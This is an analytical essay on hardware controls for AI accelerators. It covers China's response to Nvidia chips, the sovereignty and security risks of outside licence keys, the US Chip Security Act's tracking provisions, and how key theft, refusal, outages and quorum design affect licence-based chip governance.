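But a government convinced that Nvidia's chips contained a remote switch would presumably keep them out of its largest internet companies. Beijing has let those companies have tens of thousands of H200s. The companies have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA. Nvidia signs the firmware for these products too. Beijing could still block the deliveries, so the order is better evidence of the companies' fears than of the government's.

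The case that Beijing was bargaining rests mainly on timing. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that the CAC acted two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on the H20 and days after trade talks in Stockholm. The early restrictions were also informal, which made them easy to drop. A person close to the matter told the Financial Times, as reported by Fudzilla, that this "provides some room for future changes" depending on the negotiations. Bargaining explains later events less well, since Washington went on to offer a much more powerful chip and Beijing still held back most of the shipments. Beijing may have been holding out for something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but there is little direct evidence of that.

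Industrial policy explains more of China's record than fear of backdoors does, including what happened before the accusation. Chinese regulators were already steering companies away from the H20 in September 2024, according to *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024), months before anyone in Congress proposed the tracking bill. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials later considered making companies that imported H200s buy Chinese accelerators too. In July 2026, officials reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. That is a sensible way to protect an industry whose chips are good enough for inference but not yet for training, though it would make little sense as a defense against a backdoor,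 which would be just as dangerous during training.

The evidence therefore suggests that industrial policy drove most of the commercial restrictions, while security concerns shaped the rules for government users. But wanting a domestic chip industry can itself be a response to foreign power. In July 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Senior Chinese officials found this insulting. Within about a week, according to Notebookcheck, the CAC was telling ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s on security grounds. Lutnick had described dependence as the purpose of the sales, so Chinese officials could consider them dangerous without finding a backdoor in the chips.

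### Coercion without theft or use

The general argument does not depend on any accusation of bad faith. If a country's accelerators need a new licence every week and a foreign government signs the licences, that government can stop the chips by not signing. Even if the foreign government never refuses a licence or mentions that it could, the host country has to consider its likely reaction when making decisions it might dislike, about trade, a military base or a vote at the United Nations.

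The power to withhold licences can change a government's decisions even if it is never used. Suppose a government values a policy at V and believes there is a probability p that the key holder would respond by withholding licences, at a cost of L. If it simply weighs the expected costs, it will go ahead only when V is greater than p × L. With a possible loss of $10 billion and a 5% chance of retaliation, it would give up any policy worth less than $500 million. An outside observer would see no threat and no outage, and might conclude that the key was harmless.

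Key holders have reasons to keep p low. Cutting off one customer encourages the others to find new suppliers, so a sensible government would save the power for serious disputes. But the host country cannot verify another government's restraint, and an election can change it. Petrie's licences also name individual chips, so a holder could stop one ministry's machines without affecting the rest of the country. That would harm the holder much less than a general embargo and would make a threat to refuse licences more believable.

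The sovereignty objection differs from the security objection in who has to misbehave. Reber's attack requires a thief, a flaw or an accident, and better engineering makes each of those less likely, but it does not prevent coercion by the key's lawful holder. Storing the key in a perfect HSM would guarantee that only the lawful holder could refuse a licence, and that is who the host country fears. The security objection can also apply where the sovereignty objection does not. An American cloud company whose chips need licences from an American regulator is exposed to theft and outages, but the arrangement gives no foreign state power over it.

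Location verification gives an outside party much weaker leverage, because there is no signature to withhold. The outside party learns where another country keeps its chips and could punish that country for what it finds by refusing to sell it more, but this would take effect over years.

A country that replaced Nvidia's accelerators with Huawei's would still depend on a foreign government if Huawei's chips needed licences signed in Beijing. The possible remedies are to make its own chips, buy chips that need no licence, or have the key shared among states that do not trust one another.

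### Allies with the same fear

Some of America's allies have similar worries about American weapons. According to CSIS, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have all reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because of US control through the jet's embedded software, but also because of rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 said in March 2025 that the jet had no kill switch. Many European commentators accepted this but remained worried because the jets still rely on American software updates and spare parts.

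Cloud computing is the closer comparison. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70% of the European market, and US law can require them to hand over data they store in Europe. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. European governments had previously talked mostly about this kind of privacy risk. Two disputes that year made losing service seem a more practical danger.

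The first concerned the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official".

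In both versions, Khan lost his account after the sanctions. They differ on whether Microsoft imposed this or arranged it with the court, and Microsoft's careful wording does not make clear who decided. The court's other staff kept their service, and so did four judges whom the United States sanctioned in June, according to the New York Times. That autumn the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

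The other dispute involved Nayara Energy, an Indian company that runs one of the country's largest oil refineries and is 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, according to Nayara, Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to its email, collaboration software and own data without notice, although Nayara had paid for its licences in full. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European rules and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service within days. It said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running, but gave little public explanation of why it had suspended it.

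Nayara's case is the more troubling of the two for a country considering an outside key. An American supplier suspended service to an Indian company because of European sanctions, even though India does not recognise sanctions that other governments impose without the United Nations. A company that holds a governance key may have to obey every government where it does business, so the host country is exposed to all of them. Nayara had a remedy in Indian courts because Microsoft has a subsidiary and a large business to protect in India, but a foreign regulator holding a key would have neither.

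Neither incident involved accelerators. They are evidence of how companies behave when a government imposes sanctions, but one prosecutor's email account is far less important than a national fleet of accelerators. In April 2025, before either dispute became public, Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers by promising to fight in court any order to suspend cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost the case. These promises lower the risk that service will stop, but customers would still be relying on an American company to resist its own government.

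### What a key adds to existing dependence

Supporters of chip controls reasonably reply that buyers already depend on Nvidia and the US government. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips, so it could stop fixing security flaws for customers in a particular country. The US government decides who may buy new chips, and in April 2025 it halted sales of the H20 to China with little warning. Eastland reports that under the version of the Match Act now attached to the defence bill, foreign toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. Supporters argue that a government that can accept this dependence should be able to accept a licence.

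In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires data centers anywhere in the world to get a US licence before supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). It also requires export licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. These are legal requirements that don't rely on a cryptographic key. A Chinese spokesman called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

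The reply is correct that a chip without a governance key is still subject to foreign influence, but the existing kinds of dependence work differently from a governance key. When Washington stopped sales of the H20, the H20s already in China kept running. An export ban cuts off the flow of new chips, and a country feels it gradually as its existing ones age. A ban on spare parts also takes effect gradually. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western manufacturers stopped supplying Russia's airlines, which kept hundreds of Boeing and Airbus jets flying for years by stripping some jets for parts and smuggling in other parts. A country under such an embargo has time to stockpile, find substitutes or negotiate.

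Whoever holds the licence key can shut down chips that a country already has. If licences were as short as those in Petrie's firmware scheme, refusing to renew them would halt a fleet in about a week. An operator can block a firmware update by not installing it, but it could not stop a licence from expiring. The key holder also would not need the host country's help. If a Malaysian data center breaks the November rule today, American officials have to find out, build a case and then fine the company or block its next purchase. With a licence key, they could shut down the data center's chips by refusing to sign new licences.

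How much this matters depends on how a country gets its computing. A ministry that rents from an American cloud company can already lose its service overnight, as Khan did, and a key inside the chips would add little to that danger. A government that runs its own accelerators in its own data center has more to lose, because it has usually paid extra to avoid that danger. It accepts that Washington may refuse to sell it the next generation of chips, but expects to keep using the ones it has. A licence requirement would take away that assurance.

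## The case for giving an outside party a key

Supporters of outside control point out that nothing in the chip enforces an export licence, which is a legal document that names a buyer and a destination. After the sale, the US government depends on the seller and the buyer to comply, and both can make money by violating the licence.

### Why paper rules fail once a chip is sold

Smugglers usually work through a middleman. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains that a shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments hold a handful of GPUs and others hold 10,000. BIS, the US export-control agency, has too few resources to track these shipments through several countries.

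Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled in total. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5–7 billion. According to Infobae, Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the amount authorities and journalists had found was "insignificant". These claims are compatible because Nvidia was counting only detected smuggling.

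Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-center company, shows that a rule on paper can achieve little even when the seller is already suspicious. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on a list of blocked customers by the summer of 2025. That June, a US official and the Singaporean police had questioned the company's chair, Alice Huang, about whether she had sent AI technology to China instead of Malaysia. More than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed over the following eight months, according to shipping records described in a New York Times investigation, carried in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and a criminal investigation has not yet led to charges against it, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls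 on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that smuggling was implausible because AI servers are so large and heavy. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with moving such servers to China using forklifts and shipping containers.

This is good evidence that sellers and buyers cannot police themselves, but weaker evidence for any particular mechanism. A Chinese company can also rent chips that never leave Malaysia, and those chips would pass every location check. Washington's November rule on remote access addresses that problem by law. To address it in hardware, an outside party would need some control over who uses a chip, which is much more power than knowing where the chip is.

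### Hardware rules in place of broad bans

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is an early statement of the full argument. Export controls must be broad to work, but broad controls hurt American chip companies, push buyers towards other suppliers and annoy friendly governments. If the chip could enforce a rule, officials could restrict particular users and leave everyone else alone.

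CNAS proposes a security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date and it had a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, where the rules required one. Many of the necessary parts already exist for other purposes. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But companies did not generally design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. It proposes rewarding those firms with promises about export markets, such as a looser licensing policy for lower-risk customers in China.

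RAND, a research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in the same year. Its subtitle describes the trade, in which technical solutions would exempt chips from export controls that otherwise apply to them. More recently the Institute for Progress, another think tank, has extended the argument from export rules to AI safety. It compares the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers had no good way to prove how far a car had been driven. It wants a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, so that a developer could prove a model had passed a safety test without handing over the model. A tamper-proof enclosure would wipe the chip's secrets and disable it if someone tried to break in. The institute thinks $30 million over three years would pay for a convincing prototype.

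This kind of verification helps the operator, because a company that can prove it follows the rules has less need to admit inspectors. But an outside party is still needed, because the guarantee processor has to accept updates, including changes to its rules, and somebody has to sign them.

The best available answer to the sovereignty objection is that a government facing export limits may prefer chips with an outside key to no chips at all. Washington's November limits on chip sales to Malaysia and four other countries could cut the expected growth of China's AI computing by a third, according to one estimate quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's Offense Wasn't Infidelity*. But they also affect Malaysian companies that have nothing to do with China.

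But the trade only works if Washington gives up the broad restrictions, and so far Congress is adding hardware checks on top of them. The Chip Security Act is moving through Congress alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which, according to Eastland, is meant to block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act only calls for any recommendations the Commerce Secretary has on loosening export rules for chips that carry the new mechanisms. A foreign buyer would have to accept the check before knowing whether access would become easier.

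### From a location check to an off command

The proposals differ mainly in what happens when the outside party is unhappy with what it learns.

A location check does not interfere with the chip's operation, and it is inexpensive. Researchers at IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers at known locations, each costing about $25,000 a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, which is optimistic in general. Light travels 50 miles and back in roughly half a millisecond, so this accuracy requires a server close to the data center and a chip that responds almost immediately. Showing that a chip is not in China usually requires far less precision.

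Location checks have an unusually wide range of supporters. The Chip Security Act's sponsors include Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, and House members from both parties, according to an endorsement by FDD Action (2026), a hawkish foreign-policy lobby. Dorsey (2026) argued for location checks in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator and frequent critic of large companies, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. Most of these supporters care chiefly about competition with China, while another supporter, the Center for AI Safety, is best known for its work on the dangers of AI.

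An offline licence, as in Petrie's schemes, lets the outside party control whether the chip works. The chip needs no live connection because its operator can carry the signed licence to it. This approach has fewer and more technical backers: CNAS, Petrie and, in Congress, Bill Foster.

A remote off command would let the outside party stop a running chip whenever it chose. None of these supporters asks for one, and Petrie rejects the idea. The closest provision in legislation was a study ordered by the original Senate bill. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, the study was to cover "methods to modify the functionality" of chips.

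### What the Chip Security Act requires

Negotiators had not published the final text of the Act when it cleared its last obstacle in committee on 3 December 2026. Eastland's sources said the text had changed very little during the negotiations. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the bill in the House, drew up a detailed recent version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), on 28 June. The final law may differ from it in places.

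The June text covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that already fall under certain export-control categories and that companies design or market for data centers. It leaves out consumer graphics cards, ordinary central processors and network switches. The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and the bill does not direct Commerce to apply it to chips in the United States. Each covered chip must have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country the Secretary names. Four kinds of mechanism qualify:

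- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- location verification by timing a signal to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone astray.

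An operator could satisfy the first two methods without cryptography. CAIS Action Fund points out that this gives air-gapped data centers, which have no outside network connection, a way to comply. The Commerce Department would choose which methods to accept and could set different ones for different regions and companies. A trusted ally might need only a yearly inventory, while a neocloud in Malaysia might have to answer signals.

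One drawback of the flexibility, which Rehman (2026) raises in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest company could hide violations before the inspectors came. Rehman says she has no legal training, but a plain reading of the text supports her point.

From the day the Act becomes law, Commerce has 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue the final rule and impose the requirement. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, exporters would have to comply by December 2027. Within two years Commerce must also assess whether the mechanisms need improving, and it then has up to two more years to require the improvements, so, as Rehman notes, better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. The Secretary can also waive the requirements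 if they burden American competitiveness too much, subject to several conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress.

Companies would collect most of the data. The final rule "may" require them to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when they find signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. The version that a House committee passed in March required these reports. A separate clause lets Commerce check the location and ownership of exported chips itself, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and make anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips supply the information for that record.

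The text gives Commerce no way to turn off a chip. If a mechanism shows that a chip has gone to China, the chip keeps working there. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case Commerce learns that it has stopped responding but not where it went.

It is less clear whether the Act rules out a future off-switch. CAIS Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it relies on says that nothing in the Act may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. This means only that Congress has not ordered such mechanisms, which is weaker than banning them. The same text tells the Secretary to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and lets the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms afterwards. A future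 Secretary could argue that a licence is one of these. A company fighting that in court would have decent arguments, since the Act is about detecting diversion and tells the Secretary to give priority to limiting cybersecurity risks. Congress could settle the matter by changing "direct" to "permit".

### The Act's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In July, senators planned to add it, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to their version of the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). All three were in the Senate version by November. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers by then but had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

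Support grew that month. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach all three measures to the defence bill.

That made the Act likely to become law, but it had not yet passed. Eastland's sources expected the negotiators to release the full defence bill within days, and both chambers would then have to vote on it. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants its military spending. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, more cautiously put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

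### Surveillance and a second Clipper chip

Critics also say the Act would enable government surveillance. CAIS Action Fund replies that the location software would not show anyone what a chip is computing, and that Nvidia already collects far more revealing data from its customers. It adds that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

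The reply is right that checking a chip's location doesn't reveal what it computes. Timing a signal reveals a distance, and none of the mechanisms the Act lists involves reading a customer's work. The comparison with Nvidia's own monitoring is less reassuring than CAIS Action Fund intends. The group mentions that power readings could reveal when a company is training a model, which is a reason to worry about the existing data as well as to worry less about location. A customer may also reasonably mind the US government knowing something that it doesn't mind its supplier knowing.

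The enforcement clause in the June text would let Commerce build a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and user. The claim that the data stay with companies is therefore wrong, though it describes routine reporting fairly well. Rehman, who supports the Act, wants the register to be compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty. To a foreign government, the same register would be an American record of where its computing is and who uses it. The register would also be valuable to a thief, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military chips are.

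CAIS Action Fund disputes the charge that the Act would repeat the Clipper chip. It says location checks need no new hardware and cannot read anyone's data, and that companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper was a secret government program.

The answer about data is the strongest. The answer about hardware is correct for timing checks, and the bill does not direct Commerce to demand physical changes to chips. But software is easier to extend than a circuit, so customers who fear that the check might be expanded will find little comfort in a vendor's ability to install it with an update. The charge of secrecy is wrong about Clipper, which the government announced publicly and buyers avoided anyway.

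The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also fears that an attacker could use the mechanism to disable chips. This is a fair objection to the functions that the original Senate bill would have had officials study, but a weak one to audits. It is only somewhat stronger against timing software, which could crash a chip through a bug, as any firmware can, but would contain no shutdown function for an attacker to take over.

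### Foster's licence to operate

In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that his bill would have regulators write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from booting up. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking, and the bill he plans for 2027 would bring back the block on unlicensed chips. Infobae describes a chip that has to verify its licence before it connects, while Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* describes one that needs an active licence to run at all. Foster has not published a text, so it is not known who would sign the licences, how long they would last or whether chips inside the United States would need them.

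A sound reason for wanting a licence is that it could make a stolen chip worthless. A location check raises the alarm after a chip has gone missing but leaves the smuggler with a working machine. Making the chip worthless would deter people who are not deterred by a fine on a shell company that has vanished.

The security and sovereignty objections are both much stronger against this plan than against the Act. Unlike a timing check, the plan would introduce an outside signing key that a thief could steal and a permission that an outage could interrupt or the US government could refuse.

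How long a licence lasts matters more than almost anything else in the design. If each chip got one permanent licence when Nvidia sold it, Washington would have no hold over the buyer afterwards, but a smuggler could sell the chip with its licence, and the scheme would fail at its main task of preventing smuggling. For the scheme to work after the sale, licences have to expire and somebody has to be able to refuse new ones. Foster wants that power to use against smugglers, but a host country has to worry that someone will use it against the country itself.

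Longer licences would reduce the conflict but not end it. If a chip stays useful for five years and its licence lasts one, a smuggler loses at least four-fifths of the chip's working life, which would eliminate most of the profit. An honest government that fell out with Washington would have up to a year to find other chips or settle the dispute, instead of the week in Petrie's firmware example. A supporter who insisted on weekly licences would have to explain why a faster cutoff was needed. Stopping a dangerous training run might require one, but catching smugglers does not obviously do so.

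## How an outside key can fail: theft, loss, refusal and outage

A licence scheme can stop honest operators' chips even when nobody running it intends to. Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches lists three threats to the authorizer's key and its connection to the chips, and gives countermeasures for each.

| Threat | What happens | Petrie's countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Key deletion | An attacker destroys every copy of the private key, and the chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places, HSMs, physical access controls |
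| Key theft | A thief can issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch no longer works | A quorum, HSMs, physical access controls, different keys for different batches of chips |
| Network disruption | The chips and the authorizer lose contact, so no new licences arrive | Licences that last for days, emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices |

An attacker, a fire or a botched equipment change could destroy the private key, and the loss would be permanent because nobody can replace the matching public key wired into the chips. Backups make this less likely, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Encrypting the backups helps only if somebody keeps the decryption keys safe somewhere else.

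The list should also include refusal to sign. The authorizer may refuse because of a sanctions order, a legal dispute or a mistake in its records, even when the key is intact and the network works. Backups and HSMs don't help here. A quorum helps if enough of the other holders are willing to sign, and a long licence gives the operator time to negotiate or go to court. Petrie may have left refusal out because the scheme exists to let the authorizer refuse, but a wrongful refusal harms the operator as much as a lost connection does.

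Using different keys for different batches makes thefts smaller but more frequent. Suppose the authorizer divides a million chips into 20 batches, and each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one key is stolen that year is about 18%, but each key would unlock only 50,000 chips. A single key for the whole fleet would have a 1% chance of being stolen, but the thief could license all one million chips. The expected number of affected chips is 10,000 in both cases, so batching protects against losing the whole fleet in one theft but does not lower the average loss.

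### What each key lets a thief do

The same accident has very different results depending on what the key does.

| Key | If a thief gets it | If its holder loses it or goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Licence key | The thief can run chips that should have stopped | Every chip stops when its allowance runs out |
| "Off" key | The thief can stop chips that should be running | Chips keep running, and nobody can stop them remotely |
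| A chip's own key, used in location checks | The thief can fake that chip's location | That chip fails its checks but keeps running |
| Vendor's firmware-signing key | The thief can approve malicious firmware, but still has to get it installed | Chips keep running but get no more updates |

The "off" key is the most dangerous one for a thief to steal, and engineers have studied that danger in smart electricity meters. Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who controls the off switch?*, examined these meters when utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of them, with remote switches inside. In the worst case they describe, an attacker takes over a country's central control system and orders every meter to cut the power and then replace its cryptographic keys, so the utility cannot turn the meters back on. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand, millions of homes go without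 power for days or weeks, and replacing the meters takes years.

One proposed defense is to keep a regulator's key in equipment that allows only a few thousand changes of control a day. An electricity meter could also wait 14 days before acting on an order to move a customer to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect. Customers could press a button for a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours. A backup key, kept offline in a vault, could override a stolen one.

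These defenses work less well for accelerators, because the person holding the chip may be the one the rule is meant to stop. Anderson and Fuloria warn against simply giving every customer an emergency "on" switch, since people who had not paid would use it too. A smuggler would use an override on a chip in the same way. A backup key would let chips keep running if the authorizer lost its main licence key. But if a thief stole the main key, the chips would have to be told to stop accepting it, and a smuggler would not deliver that message.

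An attacker can also misuse a licence key without stealing it. An HSM signs what its connected computers send it, so an attacker who controls those computers can obtain licences. A dishonest operator might be able to do so without breaking in. In Petrie's main design, the random number that each security block sends out does not identify its chip, so an approved operator could submit numbers from smuggled chips along with its own, unless the authorizer also demanded proof of each chip's identity. Petrie does not discuss this attack, but one of his alternative blocks includes a unique ID in its request, which suggests a fix.

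Location checks fail less severely, because chips would keep running if the checks stopped working. O'Gara and colleagues point out that attackers could knock the timing servers offline by flooding them with traffic. This could still hurt honest operators if regulators followed their suggestion to assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever a measurement cannot rule that out. If a rule also made chips stop whenever their location was in doubt, the timing servers would become as critical as a licence authority.

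### Splitting the key between holders

A quorum is the usual protection against both theft and loss. The US standards agency NIST (2019) explains that a threshold scheme, in which several components sign together, can stay secure even if an attacker compromises some of them. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

If each of n holders independently has a probability p of losing its key to a thief in a year, the probability that thieves get at least k keys is

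P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. With p at 1%, a single holder gives a risk of 1%. With five holders, any three of whom can sign, the risk is about 0.001%, which is a thousand times lower.

That improvement depends on the holders failing independently. If all five use the same model of HSM, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw that opens them all, the total risk goes back up to about 0.1%. That is still a tenth of the risk with a single holder, but the shared flaw now accounts for nearly all of it. Buying from different manufacturers could therefore reduce the risk much more than adding holders with the same equipment, which would barely change it.

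The calculation also assumes that thieves must start again each year. If a thief can collect keys unnoticed for five years, each holder's risk grows to about 4.9% and the chance of losing three keys to about 0.11%. Some threshold schemes reduce this danger by letting the holders periodically replace their shares of the private key, which makes old stolen shares useless. The public key stays the same, so this would suit a chip whose public key is permanent. It would not help once a thief had enough shares at one time to reconstruct the private key.

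A quorum can make outages more or less likely, depending on how many holders must sign. Suppose each holder is unavailable 1% of the time, again independently:

- With one holder, no licences are available 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year.
- If all five holders must sign, licences are unavailable about 4.9% of the time, or 18 days a year.
- If any three of the five can sign, licences are unavailable about 0.001% of the time, or five minutes a year.

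Requiring all five signatures protects best against theft, but any one holder can then stop the whole fleet by going offline or refusing. If only three of the five are required, stopping the fleet takes three absent or unwilling holders. In general, when a licence needs k of n signatures, a thief must obtain k keys and n − k + 1 holders can block the licence, so raising k makes theft harder but blocking easier.

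An "off" command reverses the consequences. If all five holders must agree before anyone can disable a chip, an absent holder only delays the shutdown, and honest operators keep working. A very strict quorum therefore suits an "off" key but not a licence key, and using either key's quorum for the other could be dangerous.

The technology for threshold schemes is less settled than the arithmetic. NIST says these schemes typically trade off security properties such as secrecy and availability, and it has publicly called for schemes to evaluate. Ansari, discussing shared control of training runs, lists as an open question what a system should do when a signatory does not respond. Ignoring an unresponsive holder after a day would allow licensing to continue, but it would also let an attacker remove a holder from the quorum by cutting its connection.

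### How long a licence should last

In the last line of the table, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. Licences that long also delay a deliberate shutdown. O'Gara and colleagues call the right size for a licence an open question and note that smaller licences must be renewed more often.

If each chip renews its licence when half of it is used, the chip always has at least half a licence left, so the whole fleet keeps running through any outage that ends before that half runs out. But if the authorizer decides to stop the fleet, it may have to wait for a full licence to run out. The table below applies this to constantly busy chips. Its last column uses Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, where every block needs its own licence.

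| Licence length | Outage that every chip survives | Longest wait for a shutdown | Signatures needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 23,000 |
| 8 days | 4 days | 8 days | 2,900 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 770 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 63 |

No licence length gives both good protection from outages and a fast shutdown. Petrie's blocks count operations rather than days, so a chip used only occasionally could keep running much longer than the table suggests.

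The table also assumes that the chips never lose power. In Petrie's design, each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie does not say so, but this implies that a chip that loses power while the authorizer is unreachable cannot restart, even with eleven months left on its licence. An operator could not prepare by saving spare licences, because nobody can sign a random number before the chip generates it.

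This could be a serious weakness because power cuts and network failures often have the same cause. A storm, an earthquake or a war could cut off a region's data centers from power and the network at the same time. Backup generators would help, but servers also lose power during repairs and maintenance. If 1% of a fleet's chips lost power each day, about 10% would be out of action by the end of a ten-day signing outage, no matter how long their licences lasted. At 5% a day, about 40% would be.

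Petrie's earlier scheme, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), avoids this problem by suggesting that a chip could store several licences and use the next one when it restarts. A restart wastes whatever remains of the current licence but does not require a connection. However, an operator could stockpile licences and keep going after the authorizer decided to stop it. To address this, Petrie suggests that regulators require a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

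Chip hardware also limits the use of stored licences. To stop operators reusing a licence, the chip has to record each one in memory that nobody can reset, and Petrie thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits available. If the chip had 100 bits and each licence used one, licences would have to last at least 18 days on average to cover five years. Frequent restarts would use up the bits sooner.

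The embedded design could copy some of this. One of Petrie's alternative blocks replaces the random number with the block's ID and a counter, which would let an authorizer predict the next few requests and sign them in advance. The design could also include a reserve like the one in prepayment meters, perhaps 24 hours of use after each restart. The chip would have to keep a permanent count of these reserves and limit their number, or a smuggler could keep using it without authorization by restarting it every day. Neither Petrie nor anyone else appears to have worked out such a reserve for accelerators.

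### Why the licence key has to stay online

Organisations often protect their most valuable signing keys by keeping them on machines with no network connection and using them only a few times a year. Petrie's embedded design would make this very difficult because it needs so many signatures. In a footnote to his calculation about repeated random numbers, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second, though Petrie does not give the per-second rate himself. With the 10,000 blocks per chip that he uses elsewhere to estimate the circuit's size, the rate would be about 230,000 a second.

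Even with licences that last a year, the authorizer would need to produce about 63 signatures a second, and shorter licences would require more. Enough computers could sign that fast, but the key would have to be available all day to machines that accept requests from every operator in the scheme. This is a security problem because nobody could keep the key in a vault and take it out only occasionally. O'Gara and colleagues ask how licensing could work for hundreds of thousands of chips. They are mostly concerned with checking the licences, but issuing them could be at least as hard.

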